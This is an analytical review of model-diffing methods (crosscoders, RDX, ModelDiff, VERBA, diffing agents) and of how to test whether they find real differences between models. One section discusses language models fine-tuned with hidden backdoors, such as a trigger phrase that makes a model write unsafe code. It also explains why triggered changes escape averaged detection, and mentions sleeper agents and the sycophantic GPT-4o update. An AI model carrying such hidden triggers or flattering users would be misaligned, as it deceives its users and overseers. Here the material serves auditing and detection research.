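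The filters can also discard real differences. Claude flagged latents by looking for signs of harm in their descriptions, so it could easily miss an exclusive latent with an innocent-sounding description. If the crosscoder finds 90% of the important differences and the filter keeps half of those, the whole procedure finds 45%. A fair comparison would measure the misses and false reports that remain after every step, with the same amount of checking for each crosscoder.

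The synthetic data also fit the crosscoder's assumptions unusually well. Each concept is a fixed direction that a model either has at full strength or lacks. No concept is weaker in one model than in the other, and no shared concept is active on different inputs in the two models. Both cases caused many false reports in the L1 crosscoder, so a method could do well on these data and still make those mistakes on real models.

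The synthetic models have no output, so the test covers only whether representational differences exist. Adding a simple output head would make it possible to test whether those differences affect decisions. For example, if Model A's head used only 20 of the model's 51 exclusive concepts, researchers could check whether patching and steering identify those 20. They could use the same data, in which every concept is already known.

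### A pink square on bird photographs

Experimenters can control a network's training data, but not everything the network learns from it. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC, their method for comparing the concepts of two image classifiers, by adding an artificial clue to the training photographs. For one classifier, a pink square appeared on 70% of the images of one bird species, so it could help identify that species. For the other, the square appeared on half of all the images regardless of species, so it was useless as a clue.

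RSVC gave the pink-square concept a similarity near zero, meaning the second model's activations could hardly predict it. Two other concepts had high similarity, as expected if both models learned them from the birds themselves.

Despite this result, the second model's earlier layers may well detect pink squares, since it saw many of them in training. But the square doesn't help predict the species, so nothing in training favors keeping this information in the layer that feeds the head. The models differ in what they preserve for the decision, which is the kind of difference we want a comparison to find.

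This pair would also be a good test of whether the method can explain differences in decisions. If we paste the square onto photographs of other species, the first model should often mistake them for the species it associates with the square. Suppose this happens on 60 photographs that the second model labels correctly. If replacing the first model's square coefficient with the value predicted from the second model restores the correct label on 55 of them, the square explains 55 of the 60 disagreements. Replacing the coefficient of an unrelated concept should restore very few correct labels.

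False reports are harder to count here than in the synthetic data. The two classifiers learned from different images, so they may differ in ways that nobody intended. If RSVC reported a second dissimilar concept, say one for wet feathers, we couldn't mark it as wrong just because the experimenters hadn't planted it. With trained models, we can detect misses by building in a difference, but to estimate false reports we still need null comparisons, such as two classifiers trained on the same images with different seeds.

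### Groups of images that only one model puts together

The same researchers ran a broader set of tests for Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), their method for finding groups of images that are close together in only one of two models. Let r_A be image j's rank among the images closest to image i in Model A, and r_B its rank in Model B. The full formula for the difference is

G(i, j) = tanh( γ · (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B) ).

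The result is negative if the images are closer in Model A, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. γ controls how quickly the result approaches those limits. With γ = 0.1, a pair with rank 1 in Model A and 101 in Model B gets a value of almost exactly −1, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets only −0.02.

RDX then converts each value into an affinity, exp(−5G). The first pair has an affinity of about 148 and the second about 1.1. If the first pair's ranks were swapped, its affinity would be 0.007. The rank of j from i can differ from the rank of i from j, so RDX averages the two affinities.

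Next, spectral clustering divides the images into groups with high affinities within each group and low ones between groups. To get three explanations, RDX makes four groups and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which should contain images that both models arrange similarly. It shows the user a grid of nine images from each remaining group. Swapping A and B gives the groups specific to Model B.

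Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on small networks trained on altered sets of handwritten digits. For one network they labelled every 5 as a 3, and for another every 9 as a 4, so each network should mix up two digits. They trained other networks on normal and mirrored digits, giving the mirrored digits either the same labels as the normal ones or separate labels. They also applied K-means clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to each network separately. Each method produced three image grids per network, or six per comparison.

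In the comparison between the network that mixed 4s and 9s and an unaltered one, RDX's grids focused on 4s and 9s, while K-means and NMF each produced one relevant grid out of six. In the comparison between this network and the one that mixed 3s and 5s, RDX showed both alterations, K-means produced one relevant grid, and NMF produced none. With horizontally mirrored digits, NMF produced two relevant grids.

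For the bird tests, Kondapaneni and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on 112 human-named concepts and then predicts the species from those scores. They treated the list of scores as the representation and deleted one score at a time. After they deleted "spotted wing", RDX's grids showed birds with and without spots mixed together in the reduced version, and mostly spotted birds in the full version. The grids from a variant of NMF showed groups such as yellow birds, seabirds and black birds for both versions and did not reveal the missing concept.

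These results are good evidence that RDX can find small differences that separate dictionaries don't show. However, the researchers who judged the grids already knew what they had changed. A stricter test would show the grids to people who don't know what was changed, give them a list of ten possible alterations, and count how often they choose the right one. It should include pairs of models with no alteration, because RDX returns a fixed number of groups however small the differences between the models are.

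### When the weaker model looks better organised

In the earlier example of a network trained on 3s, 5s and 8s, a sparse autoencoder made the weaker version (94% accurate) look better organised than the stronger one (98%). All three grids for the weaker version showed mostly 3s, while one for the stronger version mixed 5s and 8s. Someone who didn't know the accuracies might have thought the weaker version was better. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute these results to random variation in which concepts an autoencoder finds.

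The autoencoder had only three latents, the same as the number of grids to show. Autoencoders for language models have thousands, so this example provides little evidence of how well those would do.

RDX showed groups of unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that the weaker version put close together and the stronger version kept apart. In the other direction, it showed difficult 3s and 5s that only the stronger version grouped correctly, but no 8s. Simple classifiers trained on the two representations agreed on 95% of the 3s, 95% of the 5s and 98% of the 8s, so they disagreed least on the digit missing from the second set of groups. This is weak evidence that RDX's groups are related to decisions, but with three digits the match could easily be a coincidence.

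### What RDX's success rate measures

RDX's main score, the binary success rate, is the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer together in the model the grid is supposed to describe than in the other model. RDX scored higher than the other methods in every experiment.

The comparison favours RDX because the success rate counts pairs that are closer in Model A than in the other model, using the same ranked distances that RDX clusters to find such pairs. K-means and NMF are applied to one model at a time and don't search for these pairs. Kondapaneni and colleagues also chose γ by testing several values on one comparison in each group of experiments and keeping the one with the highest success rate.

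RDX could therefore score well even when the differences are unimportant. Suppose two networks differ only in their random seed, and small random variations in distance leave half of all pairs of images closer together in the first network than in the second. A method that can choose among thousands of images will probably find some groups of nine in which nearly every pair is closer in the first network. Its success rate would be high, although the groups reflect only the seed. Running RDX on several such pairs of networks would show how high the rate must be to indicate more than a difference in seed.

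The success rate also doesn't show whether a grid reveals the built-in difference. For the network that mixed 3s and 5s, Kondapaneni and colleagues tried a version of RDX that measures distance differently. When used to find what the unaltered network groups better, the usual version produced three grids of 3s, while the other version produced one grid of 3s and two unrelated to the alteration. They warn that two methods can have the same success rate even though their grids show different things, and they recommend always looking at the images too.

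The bird model's last step decides the species directly from the named scores, so the model would also allow a test of decisions, which the success rate doesn't measure. We could fix the "spotted wing" score at its average, record which birds get a new label, and check whether those birds appear in RDX's groups more often than they would by chance.

### Language models with a hidden behaviour

The tests most relevant to AI safety use language models trained to have a hidden behaviour. For example, a model might write safe code unless the request contains a certain trigger phrase. This is called a backdoor. An investigator is given the original and altered models and tries to identify the change without being told what it was. Repeating this with many hidden behaviours gives a detection rate.

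A detection rate needs two controls. Some of the altered models should have ordinary fine-tuning and no hidden behaviour, to measure how often investigators report a hidden behaviour that isn't there. Another group of investigators should be able to talk to the models but not see their activations. If they identify 70% of the behaviours and investigators with a crosscoder identify 75%, conversation alone accounts for most of the crosscoder group's success. The title of a paper by Kempf and colleagues makes the related claim that simple baselines are competitive for model diffing.

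Researchers have used model diffing on backdoored models since at least 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken say an analysis from that year, which Bricken co-wrote, revealed mechanisms behind "sleeper agent" models. Success with a known backdoor is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often investigators would find one without knowing what to look for.

A good result on synthetic data may not carry over to hidden-behaviour tests. These usually compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, and in preliminary experiments Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method could struggle with such pairs. They ran into "mirror features", which earlier work had also noted. The name suggests matching latents in the two models' reserved groups, which would make a shared concept look like two exclusive ones. Other crosscoders have the opposite problem. For example, the BatchTopK crosscoder produced no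 exclusive latents for the medical version of Gemma.

### Some built-in behaviours may be too easy to find

To create a hidden behaviour, researchers often fine-tune a model on a small set of examples about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves obvious traces. A method that finds these traces may still fail on a behaviour that emerged during months of varied training.

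Averaging over many texts can reveal a small, constant shift in the activations. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 1 to the activations on every text, because the model has become slightly more inclined towards the subject. Other changes vary randomly from text to text and have a typical length of 5, so they hide the shift on a single text. If we average the difference between the models over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks to 5/√10,000 = 0.05, while the shift stays at 1, which is 20 times as large.

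Now suppose the same vector appears only after a trigger phrase, which occurs in one text in 10,000. Its average length across texts is 0.0001, far below the remaining noise of 0.05, so the investigator would first have to find a text with the trigger. A method that detects every constant behaviour could therefore miss every triggered one, even though the change is equally large when it occurs.

Researchers could measure how much the method relies on signs of narrow training by training a series of models with the same hidden behaviour but increasing amounts of ordinary text mixed into the fine-tuning data. For each model, they would check that the behaviour was still there and record the detection rate. If detection fell from 90% to 10% while the behaviour stayed the same, the method was mostly detecting signs of narrow training.

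The check on behaviour is necessary because a trace can appear without the behaviour. For example, the "toxic persona" latent became more active in a model that showed no misalignment in tests. Counting that latent as a successful detection would have credited the method with finding misalignment that the model hadn't shown.

### Training data don't determine the mechanism

Even when experimenters know exactly what a model was trained on, they may not know what it learned. Suppose they train a model to write unsafe code whenever the phrase "blue harvest" appears in a request. The model might respond to the whole phrase, to the word "harvest", or to any phrase that seems out of place. If a comparison method reports a latent for out-of-place phrases, the experimenters could be wrong to count it as a miss.

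We can narrow down the possibilities by testing the model on each word alone, the two words in reverse order, and other odd phrases. If "purple furniture" also produces unsafe code, the experimenters' description of the backdoor was too narrow. These tests should come before scoring, because the right answer depends on what the model does, not what its trainers intended.

One of the bird tests shows that this can happen even with a concept that people have named. After Kondapaneni and colleagues deleted the "yellow back" score, RDX's grids mixed birds that had coloured backs and black faces with birds that had the reverse pattern. Some of the birds were red, not yellow. They suspect that the score also responds to bright red and helps the model tell the two colour patterns apart. If so, the score's name doesn't fully describe what they removed.

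It is even harder to predict how a trained behaviour will show up in the activations. If fine-tuning only connects the trigger to a direction for insecure code that the original model already had, a method that looks for new directions might correctly report none. Benchmark designers who assumed that fine-tuning would add a new direction would wrongly count this result as a failure.

### Known differences that nobody planted

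Tests can avoid the problem of artificial training by using differences between real models that researchers have already found by other means. One example is Qwen's censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find something like it because earlier work had documented refusals on such topics in a DeepSeek model. The ordinary crosscoder, like the DFCs, had a latent for this censorship, but 1,897 other latents looked more exclusive. An investigator who checked only its 1,310 most exclusive latents, the number that the smallest DFC reserved for each model, would have missed it.

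One known difference is too few to estimate a detection rate, and the researchers knew what to look for. A better test would use past updates that caused problems after release, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with its predecessor might have revealed the sycophancy before release, but as of March 2026 it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models.

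A company that still has both versions could test this by mixing the pair with pairs of consecutive versions that caused no known problems, and giving them all to investigators who don't know which is which. The investigators would examine a fixed number of latents of their choice in each pair and report any change in behaviour they expect. The company could then check whether they identified the sycophancy and how many warnings they gave about the other updates.

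## Does the difference predict which inputs the models decide differently?

If a representational difference explains why two models disagree, it should also indicate where they will disagree next. We can test this without intervening on either model:

1. Find a difference using one set of inputs.
2. Write down which new inputs it should affect, and what each model should decide on them.
3. Run both models on inputs that played no part in finding the difference.
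4. Compare the disagreement rate on the flagged inputs with the rate on the rest, and count the disagreements that the prediction missed.

In the blue jay example, Model 1 relies on the barred tail and Model 2 on the wing pattern and open sky. The tail difference predicts a disagreement when a tail is visible but Model 2's activations don't indicate one. Model 1 should then answer "blue jay" and Model 2 "bluebird". On 100 new photographs with the same proportions as before, this prediction flags the ten jays with hidden wings. The models disagree on all ten, so precision is 100%. They disagree on 20 photographs in total, so recall, the share of disagreements flagged, is 50%.

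These numbers should be compared with baselines. Flagging every photograph would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. A stronger baseline flags the photographs where Model 1's top two scores are closest, because small differences of any kind can change the label there. If this baseline predicts disagreements just as well, the tail adds nothing to the prediction.

### Maple photographs

Kondapaneni and colleagues came close to running such a test with RDX, their method for finding groups of images that only one of two models places close together. They compared CLIP, a vision model that learned to match images with captions, with CLIP-iNat, a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist. The test images showed four species of maple. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations to get decisions they could compare. The classifiers were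 75.2% accurate for CLIP and 79.6% for CLIP-iNat.

RDX produced five groups of nine photographs that CLIP-iNat places close together and CLIP does not. The table shows the four groups whose classification the researchers discuss.

| Group | Species | CLIP-iNat correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar maple leaves in varied seasons and light | 9 sugar | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Young, bushy trees near rocks and water | 7 silver, 1 Norway, 1 red | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
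| Red maple leaves in autumn colours | 9 red | Reasonably good | Reasonably good |
| Silver maple leaves, some green and some in autumn colours | 9 silver | Reasonably good | Reasonably good |

The last two groups suggested to Kondapaneni and colleagues that CLIP organises maple leaves more by colour or season than by species. If so, CLIP's classifier should confuse red and silver maples in autumn. But it did reasonably well on both groups, and the researchers conclude that this difference may not matter for classification.

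The other two groups look more promising, but nine photographs are very few. An exact paired test shows how few. Photographs that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better. If the two are equally good, each remaining photograph is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. When all n of these photographs favour the same classifier, the two-sided p-value is

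p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

In the most favourable case for the sugar maples, CLIP-iNat alone is right on two photographs and CLIP alone on none, which gives p = 0.5. For the trees near water, the most favourable split is four to none, which gives p = 0.125. The evidence is weaker if CLIP alone is right on any photograph. A split of five to one for the trees near water, for example, gives p = 0.22. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least six photographs that all favour the same model, since five give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031.

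Pooling the two groups could just reach this threshold, with six photographs against none. But the researchers singled out these groups because the classifiers' predictions differed on them, so the p-value would exaggerate the evidence. The photographs also aren't independent. RDX selected them because CLIP-iNat places them close together. A linear classifier tends to give nearby points the same label, so if it gets one photograph right, it will probably get most of the others right too.

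CLIP-iNat's classifier is better than CLIP's overall, so we would expect it to get about 0.4 more right on nine maple photographs chosen at random. Even a convincing gap within a group therefore isn't enough unless it is larger than the gap elsewhere. Counting correct answers also misses some disagreements, since both classifiers can be wrong about a sugar maple when one calls it a red maple and the other a Norway maple.

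A proper follow-up would collect 50 new photographs of young silver maples near water and 50 of silver maples in other settings. If the pattern in the original group held, CLIP-iNat would be right and the other classifier wrong on about 22 of the first 50, which is more than enough for the paired test. The second 50 would show whether the setting matters. Someone who has not seen either classifier's answers should choose the photographs.

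The number of groups that RDX finds does not indicate how much the classifiers differ. On photographs of crows and ravens, CLIP and CLIP-iNat had almost equal accuracies (79.0% and 78.7%), yet RDX again produced five groups in each direction. One of the CLIP groups showed footprints. This group may still matter, because classifiers with similar accuracies can disagree on many inputs. We could easily test this by collecting new photographs of crow and raven tracks and checking whether the two classifiers disagree about them more often than about photographs of the birds.

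Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that "more work needs to be done to link these representational differences to performance differences", and note that only some of the maple groups matched differences in classification. They suggest building information from the classifiers into RDX. This could make the groups more relevant to decisions, but it would also increase the need for new photographs, because RDX would then form groups partly from the outcome they are supposed to predict.

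### Differences that disappear after alignment

The researchers aligned the two models' representations before making the comparison that produced the maple groups in the table. They looked for a matrix M that maximises CKA(AM, B), the similarity between one model's activations A, transformed by M, and the other model's activations B. They fitted M on 70% of the images and used the other 30% to choose the best version.

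Without alignment, one of the groups specific to CLIP showed maples in autumn foliage. After the researchers aligned CLIP-iNat with CLIP, RDX no longer selected that part of the data. They conclude that both models can represent autumn foliage, but that CLIP-iNat's original representation gives it less priority.

RDX compares distances, which can differ between two models even when linear classifiers on them make the same decisions. Suppose both models represent a leaf by its colour and its shape, but the colour coordinate is ten times as large in CLIP. CLIP then places leaves of the same colour close together and CLIP-iNat does not, so RDX reports a group. A linear classifier on CLIP can make up for this by dividing its weight on colour by ten. It then gives exactly the same labels as the classifier on CLIP-iNat, so the group predicts no disagreements.

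Differences that vanish after alignment are less likely to predict where the models' decisions differ, but they can still matter, because scale can affect a classifier that has little training data or a penalty on large weights. Maximising CKA may also leave a difference in a low-variance direction that another linear map would have removed. Kondapaneni and colleagues add that two different alignments could do equally well on the training objective and lead to different explanations. A group that recurs across several alignments would therefore be a better basis for a prediction than one that appears only once.

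### Changing the feature in the input

A prediction can be correct even if the explanation behind it is wrong. If CLIP's classifier also failed on the 50 new silver maples near water, the cause might be the water, the age of the trees or their distance from the camera. These features occur together in natural photographs, so collecting more photographs won't necessarily show which one caused the failures.

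*ModelDiff* (2022) compares two training procedures by how their models' predictions depend on the training examples, and uses the result to infer a feature that one procedure's models rely on more than the other's. It then tests this inference by altering inputs to add or change the feature and measuring how differently the two sets of models respond. Its three case studies cover standard data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images), ImageNet pre-training, and optimiser settings.

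We could add water to 100 photographs of silver maples in dry places. Suppose this changes 30 of the labels from CLIP's classifier and five from CLIP-iNat's. The difference of 25 percentage points is evidence that CLIP's classifier relies more on the background. If both classifiers changed 30 labels, the water would affect their decisions but wouldn't explain how they differ. We could also add something else, such as a meadow, to check whether any edit of that size has the same effect.

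ModelDiff uses training data and predictions to compare training procedures. CLIP and CLIP-iNat are two particular models, so a feature that separates them may be an accident of one training run. But the counterfactual check doesn't depend on how we found the feature, so it would work equally well for a group from RDX or a latent from a crosscoder, provided that we can edit the feature without changing much else. An edit that has no effect doesn't rule out the internal concept, because a model can sometimes infer an erased feature from the rest of the image, as the experiment with ships and the sea showed.

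### Predicting disagreements from the outputs

Finding a feature inside the models takes a lot of work, so we should check how well we could have predicted the disagreements without looking inside them.

The most direct approach is to train a third model to predict where the two models disagree. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) does this for two classifiers f and g that each output 0 or 1. It labels an input 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise, then trains a decision tree to predict this label. Each branch that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule with a range for every relevant feature.

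The researchers trained f on the first part of a dataset, and g on that part plus a second part they had altered. One dataset describes invented loan applicants. After a large shift in age, salary and education level, the method produced four rules. One covers applicants with a high salary, a low education level and an age above 109. Only the artificial shift could have produced such applicants, so the rule points to the source of the disagreement between f and g.

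The table shows how well unrestricted trees predicted disagreements on held-out data about electricity prices, averaged over ten runs.

| Alteration | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 93% | 39% | 39% | 62 |
| Values of features permuted | 59% | 55% | 51% | 550 |
| Large fixed shift | 97% | 86% | 84% | 45 |

The 93% accuracy in the first row is slightly lower than a tree would get by never predicting a disagreement. With precision and recall both at 39%, disagreements must make up about 6% of the test data, so such a tree would be right about 94% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative, and they show that the method works well only for the large shift. For that shift, requiring each rule to cover at least 1% of the training data cut the number of rules to about eight and hardly affected precision or recall. With small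 random noise, the same requirement left two rules and a recall of 25%.

Rules like these need inputs with meaningful features, such as age and salary. For photographs, the baseline would be an ordinary image classifier trained to predict where the models disagree. If it flagged the same maples as RDX, RDX would still offer a description people can understand, but it would not predict disagreements any better than the classifier.

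### What the models' internals add

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) tested this for simple classifiers. The researchers gave a language model a sample of inputs with the outputs of two classifiers and asked it to describe how the classifiers differ. A second language model predicted the second classifier's outputs from the description, new inputs and the first classifier's outputs. The researchers then swapped the classifiers, repeated the test and averaged the results.

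For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20–25% of inputs, the descriptions led to an overall accuracy of up to 80%, but ignoring the description and copying the first tree's output would already give 75–80%. Doda and colleagues also report accuracy separately for inputs where the classifiers agree and where they disagree, which is much more useful.

Their blood donation dataset has two classes, so the predicting model must either repeat the first classifier's answer or reverse it. Accuracy on disagreements is therefore the same as recall, and errors on agreements are false alarms. The table shows results for decision trees when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the descriptions. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the trees disagree on 22.5% of inputs.

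| Information given to Gemini | Accuracy on disagreements | Accuracy on agreements | Predicted disagreements that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 70% | 83% | 54% |
| Inputs, outputs and the trees' rules | 75% | 94% | 78% |

The descriptions were informative even without the rules, since 54% is more than twice the rate of disagreement. Adding the rules mainly reduced false alarms. The gain in accuracy on disagreements is small compared with its margin of error (12 percentage points with the rules), and each test set had only about 78 rows.

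This is the clearest evidence in these studies that access to the inside of a model can improve predictions of disagreement, but decision trees are an unusually favourable case because their rules are the whole model in readable form. A description could repeat the second tree's rules, and the predicting model could then work out the answer without any insight into how the trees differ. When the researchers supplied the weights of logistic regressions and small neural networks, accuracy stayed within the margin of error or rose modestly, typically by 3–5%. The activations of a large network are even harder to interpret, so they might help less than the trees' rules did unless a method such as dictionary learning makes them readable.

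### Held-out prompts for language models

With language models, the differences are usually tendencies in how they write responses. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods for finding these differences in responses to 1,000 real user prompts. The simpler method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of responses, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other runs both models' responses through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for sparse autoencoder latents that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

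They then tested each hypothesis on 500 other prompts. A judge model read both responses without knowing which model had written which, and decided which one showed the behaviour more, or that neither did. From these verdicts the researchers calculated two scores:

- **Frequency:** the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the responses.
- **Accuracy:** among those prompts, the share on which the judge chose the model named in the hypothesis.

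Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy in a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). This gives the same score of 0.1 to a rare behaviour that always identifies the right model (10% frequency, 100% accuracy) and a universal one that is barely better than guessing (100% frequency, 55% accuracy). Kempf and colleagues also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, and recorded how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original data.

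The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were similarly frequent and interesting. The simpler method gave more abstract descriptions. For example, when the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported an increase in tables, while the autoencoder method reported an increase in the characters used to draw them. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

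Neither method used the activations of the models under comparison. The autoencoder's only input was their text, so the result sets a baseline that internal comparison has to beat but doesn't show that internal comparison is unnecessary.

The held-out test is also easier than predicting disagreements, because the judge sees the responses. One hypothesis was that a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. The judge found this behaviour on 17 prompts (3.4%) and identified the right model on all of them. This confirms which model gives harmful advice, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked out those 17 prompts beforehand. To test that, the judge would have to predict whether the two responses will differ from only the prompt and the hypothesis.

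*Diffing agents*, described in an informal research update from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, come closer to predicting which inputs two models decide differently. An agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and revises its hypotheses over at most ten rounds. It must report both what differs and when. In one test, the team made a model follow an odd instruction whenever a prompt met some condition, and scored the agent separately on the behaviour and the condition. One model answered in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that it answered in French when prompts were shorter than about 175 characters, and received full marks.

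The agents were generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition behind it. In one case, a model changed its Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but missed what triggered it. Someone relying on its report would correctly predict the direction of a disagreement but would expect disagreements on far too many prompts. Google DeepMind cautions that the result may depend on the behaviours and conditions it chose. Agents that could compare two models did better than agents with only one on almost all of the subtler changes, and rarely reported differences between identical models.

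### A difference that the outputs rarely show

Both projects missed the same hidden behaviour, which was that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned through fine-tuning to assume its user is female. Both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed responses, which was true but wasn't what its makers had intended. Google DeepMind regards this as a failure of the test model, because fine-tuning had changed so much else. That may be fair to the agent, but an auditor who needed to find the assumption would still have missed it.

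Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model does assume the user is female when asked what to wear to a wedding, but a language model rated only 57 of their 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption. They collected 200 responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of responses, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

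An internal difference could be most useful for predicting which inputs the models will decide differently. If fine-tuning made a latent for female users more active on ordinary prompts, a researcher could predict that the models would differ on questions about clothes, and write such questions. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed its assumption about the user's gender, but they did not test this. Researchers could test it by having agents predict which of several hundred new prompts would produce different responses, and giving only half of the agents a list of the latents that changed most. The difference in precision and recall between the two groups would measure what the latents contributed.

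Output probabilities provide more information than finished text but less than full access to the models. Kempf and colleagues looked for tokens where the two Gemini models' predictions diverged most, after dividing the divergence by the models' combined uncertainty. They then had each model continue from those points 20 times. In one example, all of one model's continuations used double dollar signs around a formula, and all of the other's used single ones. The method located real disagreements very precisely, but most were about formatting.

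### Does a count of latents explain a better model?

Many studies use a representational difference to explain results that are already known. Without new predictions, it is easy to find an explanation that seems to fit. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a version of Gemma 2 9B performs better after SimPO, a method for fine-tuning a model on preferences between answers. They measured performance by the model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. SimPO raised the overall rating by 20 points, which means the fine-tuned model would win about 53% of comparisons with its predecessor. After a correction for writing style, the gain was 15 points.

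The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two models. No latent was specific to either model by the norm score, and most scores were between 0.3 and 0.6. They then compared each model with the original base model instead, which gave 92 latents unique to the SimPO model and 113 unique to its predecessor. Claude 3 Opus described each of these latents from the texts that activated it most and sorted the latents into categories. The researchers compared the share of latents in each category.

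They report large changes, including 32.8% more emphasis on safety, 43.8% more on linguistic capabilities and 151.7% more on following instructions. The published shares fit totals of 89 and 112 categorised latents, so we can work out the counts.

| Category | Predecessor | SimPO | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
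| Specialised capabilities, such as code and mathematics | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The first two increases come from one additional latent each. Most of the reported change comes from dividing by a smaller total, since the same number of latents in both models would already count as a 26% increase. The 151.7% increase is consistent with a change from two latents to four, or from one to two. If both sets of latents came from the same distribution, a difference in shares as large as the one for safety would arise by chance about a third of the time. Retraining the crosscoders with different seeds could easily change the counts by more than these differences.

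Changes in latents only loosely match changes in performance by category. Linguistic latents increased and ratings rose in German and Chinese, while latents for code and mathematics decreased and the mathematics rating fell by 12 points after the style correction. But the coding rating rose by 6 points after the same correction. Instruction following had the largest reported increase in latents but the second-smallest rating gain before the correction, at 12 points. Boughorbel and colleagues note that the latents did not reflect the drop in ratings for Japanese and Korean, and suggest that the crosscoder's training data may have lacked those languages.

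There is little reason to expect the number of latents to measure a capability. One latent that is active in every refusal could affect safety more than ten that respond to rare topics. A latent that activates on text about false claims may not help the model avoid making them, so having fewer latents under "hallucination detection" doesn't show that a model checks its answers less.

The researchers describe latents that pass their tests as causally unique to a model, but those tests measure how well a latent fits each model's activations. Their main analysis does not use patching or steering to check whether the latents affect the answers people prefer, and they acknowledge that it cannot definitively establish causal links between the latents and performance. The direct comparison may have been more informative. SimPO slightly changed how much people preferred the model's answers, but the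 crosscoder found no latents that it could assign to only one model. This would make sense if SimPO mostly changed how strongly the model uses concepts it already had.

A predictive version of the study would start with prompts on which people had not yet compared the two models. The researchers would use the latents to predict where the SimPO model's answer would win, then collect the votes. They would need a baseline that uses answer length and formatting, since the style correction alone removes a quarter of the overall gain. If adding the latents improved on that baseline, the researchers would reverse the changes in those latents in the SimPO model, have it generate new answers to the same prompts, and check whether its advantage disappeared on the prompts where they had predicted it would win.
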